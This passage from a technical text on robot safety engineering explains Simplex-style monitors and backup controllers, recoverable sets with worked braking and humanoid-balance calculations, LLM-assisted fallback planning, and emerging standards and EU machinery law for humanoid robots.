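The design has three parts. A capable controller performs the task, and it could be a learned policy because nobody has to prove that it is safe. A simple backup controller can do little except bring the robot to a safe state, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly. A monitor switches control between the two.

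The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Let $\varphi(x,\tau)$ be the robot's state a time $\tau$ after the backup takes over in state $x$. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup keeps the robot and people safe from then on:

$$R = \{\,x : \varphi(x,\tau) \text{ is safe for all } \tau \ge 0\,\}$$

At every check, the monitor determines which states the capable controller could reach before the next opportunity to switch. If they all lie in $R$, the capable controller continues. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the backup immediately. A robot that starts in $R$ therefore either stays there or switches to the backup while still inside it, however badly the capable controller behaves.

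Each backup has its own recoverable set, meaning the states from which it can keep the robot safe. Cutting the motors was a safe backup for Amazon's delivery drone on its pad, but 66 m above the ground the drone was far outside that backup's recoverable set. Pulling over would have been safe for the Cruise robotaxi if nobody had been underneath it.

With Simplex, engineers no longer have to verify a network with billions of parameters, but they still have to verify the backup, the monitor and the physical model they used to calculate $R$. If that model assumes good brakes and a dry floor, the guarantee holds only under those conditions.

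### Braking on a wet floor

A wheeled robot shows how this can fail. It travels at 1.5 m/s, and its backup is to brake as hard as its tyres allow. With friction coefficient $\mu$, the braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

On a dry floor with $\mu$ = 0.6, this is 0.19 m. On a wet one with $\mu$ = 0.15, it is 0.76 m.

Suppose the monitor needs 0.1 seconds to react, during which the robot covers 0.15 m, and the engineers add a safety margin of 0.10 m. Using the dry figure, the monitor starts the stop 0.44 m before an obstacle. If the floor is wet, the robot has 0.29 m left for braking after the delay. It hits the obstacle at

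$$\sqrt{1.5^2 - 2 \times 0.15 \times 9.81 \times 0.29} \approx 1.2 \text{ m/s}$$

This is almost 80% of its original speed. The monitor and the brakes both worked as designed, but the robot was outside its recoverable set when the backup began.

As with the arm that braked too late with a longer tool, the fallback depends on self-assessment, so the robot needs a current estimate of its grip before an emergency. Gentle driving can't provide this estimate, because slowing down at 1 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of only 0.10 and the robot responds identically on both floors. A short braking test at 2 m/s² distinguishes them, because the wet floor can provide only 1.5 m/s² and the wheels start to slip. A test lasting a tenth of a second reduces the robot's speed by about 0.2 m/s. However, it measures only the floor under the wheels, so it can miss a puddle three metres ahead.

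The robot could also always drive as if the floor were wet. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so with a quarter of the friction the robot needs to halve its speed to stop in the same distance. At 0.75 m/s, it stops in 0.19 m even on the wet floor. The lower speed might halve the number of deliveries a robot makes in a long corridor, but make no difference to one that spends most of its time waiting for a lift.

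### When a walking robot can still recover

A standing robot also has a recoverable set, and a simplified model makes it easy to calculate. Treat the robot as a single mass at a constant height $h$. Let $x$ be the mass's horizontal distance ahead of the ankle and $v$ its forward speed. The capture point is the place where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest:

$$\xi = x + v\sqrt{h/g}$$

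A humanoid robot can stop without taking a step as long as its capture point lies under its foot. This point is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass plus its horizontal velocity times √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. For a height of 0.9 m, the square root is 0.30 seconds. If the centre of mass is directly above the ankle and the foot extends 15 cm in front of the ankle, the robot can recover from a forward speed of up to about 0.5 m/s without stepping.

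Holding a 23 kg load, the most Digit 5 can lift, 40 cm in front of a 129 kg body moves the combined centre of mass forward by 6 cm. If the robot doesn't lean back to compensate, the highest recoverable speed falls from 0.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s. A monitor that doesn't know about the load would still use the 0.5 m/s limit, so it would wrongly report speeds between the two as recoverable.

Once the capture point has passed the toes, the robot has to step quickly. The point's distance beyond the toes doubles about every 0.21 seconds. If that distance starts at 5 cm and the robot can place a foot up to 40 cm beyond its toes, the point reaches that limit after three doublings, or 0.63 seconds. If a step takes 0.4 seconds, 0.23 seconds remain for detection and decision. If a weakened hip motor lengthens the step to 0.55 seconds, only 0.08 seconds remain.

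A robot that can no longer avoid falling can still soften its fall. If its legs lower its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 m on the way down, they absorb up to 44% of the energy that would otherwise go into the impact. This also requires working knees, but the robot doesn't have to fully regain its balance.

### What each fallback takes for granted

Every fallback relies on some remaining ability. The table compares the main options for a robot with legs or wheels.

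| Fallback | What must still work | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Brakes, or a posture that needs no power | A standing humanoid falls |
| Stop and stay standing | Balance, leg motors, battery | One of these fails during the wait |
| Slow down | Speed control, some remaining grip | The harm comes from moving at all |
| Retreat | Steering or walking, knowledge of the way back | Someone is behind or underneath |
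| Lower the load | Grip, arm strength, a clear surface in reach | The arm is the part that has failed |
| Kneel or sit | Both legs, balance on the way down, clear floor | A leg has failed, or the person is too close |
| Ask a person | A connection, an attentive person, safety meanwhile | Harm comes before the answer |

Slowing down is usually the best first response to a vague suspicion, because the robot can still choose any other response afterwards, and most of them are easier at low speed. It also causes little disruption if the alarm was false. Kneeling causes more, because a kneeling robot may block an aisle or trip someone. A robot that knelt whenever anyone walked past in a busy warehouse would get little work done. Agility's plan to step aside or stop in some cases and sit down in others therefore makes sense.

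When several abilities are in doubt, a designer can order the fallback steps so that each requires less of the robot than the one before. A humanoid with a weak knee and a 23 kg box has 18% more weight to lower than one with empty hands, so it should put the box down first if a shelf is close. If no surface is in reach, kneeling slowly with the box may still be better than standing and waiting for help. After kneeling, the robot can cut its own power, and from then on almost none of its parts need to work.

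Agility gives staff a pendant that can stop a robot. A worker can use it in time if Digit is walking towards a colleague, but once Digit starts to fall, the worker has about a second and a half to notice, decide and press, and a stop command doesn't restore the robot's balance. Because the pendant can lose communication with the robot, Agility made lost communication trigger the category 1 stop, as the button does.

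### Planning a fallback after an anomaly

A fixed fallback sequence suits a robot in a warehouse aisle, but a drone over a city may have to choose between landing on a roof, landing in a field and returning to base. The right choice depends on what has gone wrong, and the failure alarms described in the previous section don't determine which option to use.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines a fast anomaly detector with a slower language model. The detector uses a language model to turn a description of the current scene into a list of numbers, then measures how similar that list is to those for ordinary scenes. If the scene is unusual enough, the slower, larger model assesses whether the anomaly matters and which of several prepared fallbacks to use. The detector identified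 anomalies better than larger GPT models that reasoned about each scene in words, even when the detector used a fairly small language model.

The slow model may need seconds, and the robot keeps moving. At 5 m/s, a drone that waits two seconds for advice travels 10 m, perhaps past the only roof on which it could have landed. The planner therefore prepares a path to every fallback in advance and makes all of these paths begin with the same movements, for at least as long as the slow model needs. In the terms used above, if there are $n$ fallbacks with recoverable sets $R_1$ to $R_n$ and the advice takes a time $T$, the drone's state has to satisfy

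$$x(t+T) \in R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

The drone can then follow whatever advice it receives, but it must fly more cautiously to keep every option within reach at once. Engineers can reduce the need for this caution by offering fewer fallbacks or using a faster model.

A successor, FORTRESS, does more of the reasoning before an alarm. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) use a model that handles images and text to identify possible failures and safe destinations during normal operation. When a monitor raises an alarm, the planner already has a list of destinations and only has to find a safe path to one of them. Engineers no longer need to write every fallback by hand. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on a real quadrotor. The stored destinations can go out of date, for example if a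 van parks on a landing area that was clear a minute earlier.

Both systems deal more with unfamiliar scenes than with changes to the robot's own body. If a rotor has lost a fifth of its thrust, the planner may still count a roof as a fallback when the drone can no longer reach it, because the recoverable sets come from a model of the healthy drone. When a separate mismatch check raises an alarm, the planner should drop the most demanding fallbacks first.

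### A fixed backup or one that adapts

The great advantage of a fixed backup is that engineers can examine it before the robot leaves the factory. The braking rule for a single floor is short, and they can test it a thousand times. An adaptive backup could estimate the friction and brake earlier on a wet floor, which the fixed rule cannot do. But the estimate can be wrong, and in an emergency there is no further backup to correct it. PEA's simpler variant, which misidentified a short delay as a reversed arm, would have been dangerous in an emergency stop.

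There is a middle course, but its safety depends on what the robot assumes by default. One robot might assume a dry floor and slow down when its estimator reports water, while another assumes a wet floor and speeds up when its estimator reports good grip. With a perfect estimator, they behave identically. If the estimator stops reporting, the first robot drives at full speed across every wet patch, while the second continues at half speed and stops in time. The second design still fails if the estimator reports grip that isn't there, so the robot should return to half speed after a few metres without fresh evidence of grip.

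The same arrangement would suit a humanoid. Engineers could verify that the backup kneel works with the weakest knees and heaviest load they are prepared to allow, and let the robot work closer to people only if it has recently measured its legs as stronger than that minimum. A robot that measured itself as weaker than the minimum would have to stay behind its barrier. The robot's estimate would never change the backup, only how close the capable controller may go to the edge of the recoverable set.

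This is a better use of adaptation than letting the robot learn a new way to kneel, at least near people. But a damaged rover that is far from help and has no working backup may have little to lose by trying an unverified backup, if waiting is worse.

### Standards and law

No published standard yet covers humanoid robots that fall when switched off. ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, but in mid-2026 Agility, which contributes to the committee, described it as still being written. A related American technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, was also in preparation. In October, Koetsier (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that rules for humanoids without fences were nowhere near ready, although several companies expect to deliver such robots within 18 months. Research may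 not fill the gap quickly either. Of the 121 studies Sárosi (2025) reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, most concerned physical safety and fewer dealt with standards.

Manufacturers normally help write standards because they know the machines best. Agility also has a commercial interest in a standard that its own design can meet, so the committee needs members who will ask about trigger distances and kneeling times.

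European law will apply before the standard does. Agility plans to bring Digit 5 to the European Union, where the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the existing directive in January 2027. The regulation has specific requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning roughly that their behaviour can change through machine learning:

- The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
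- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine's learning nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard.

The last requirement favours the middle course described above. It seems to allow a robot to adjust its speed within limits from the manufacturer's risk assessment, but not to rewrite those limits after a few days without problems on a dry floor.

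The regulation also requires an independent body, rather than the manufacturer, to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. It doesn't define how much a system has to change to count as self-evolving. Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, and if the network's weights stay frozen after delivery, a manufacturer might argue that it doesn't evolve. The distinction makes little difference to the safety of people nearby, because a frozen network can also miss someone in an unfamiliar uniform, and the robot's knees wear out whether or not its software changes.

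Agility wants AI safety standards to require monitoring after deployment, to catch underperforming models and conditions not anticipated during development. This would help with the detector, provided that somebody also measures the kneel. At the start of every shift, with nobody nearby, a test could time each robot's descent with and without a load and compare it with the distance at which the robot starts to kneel.
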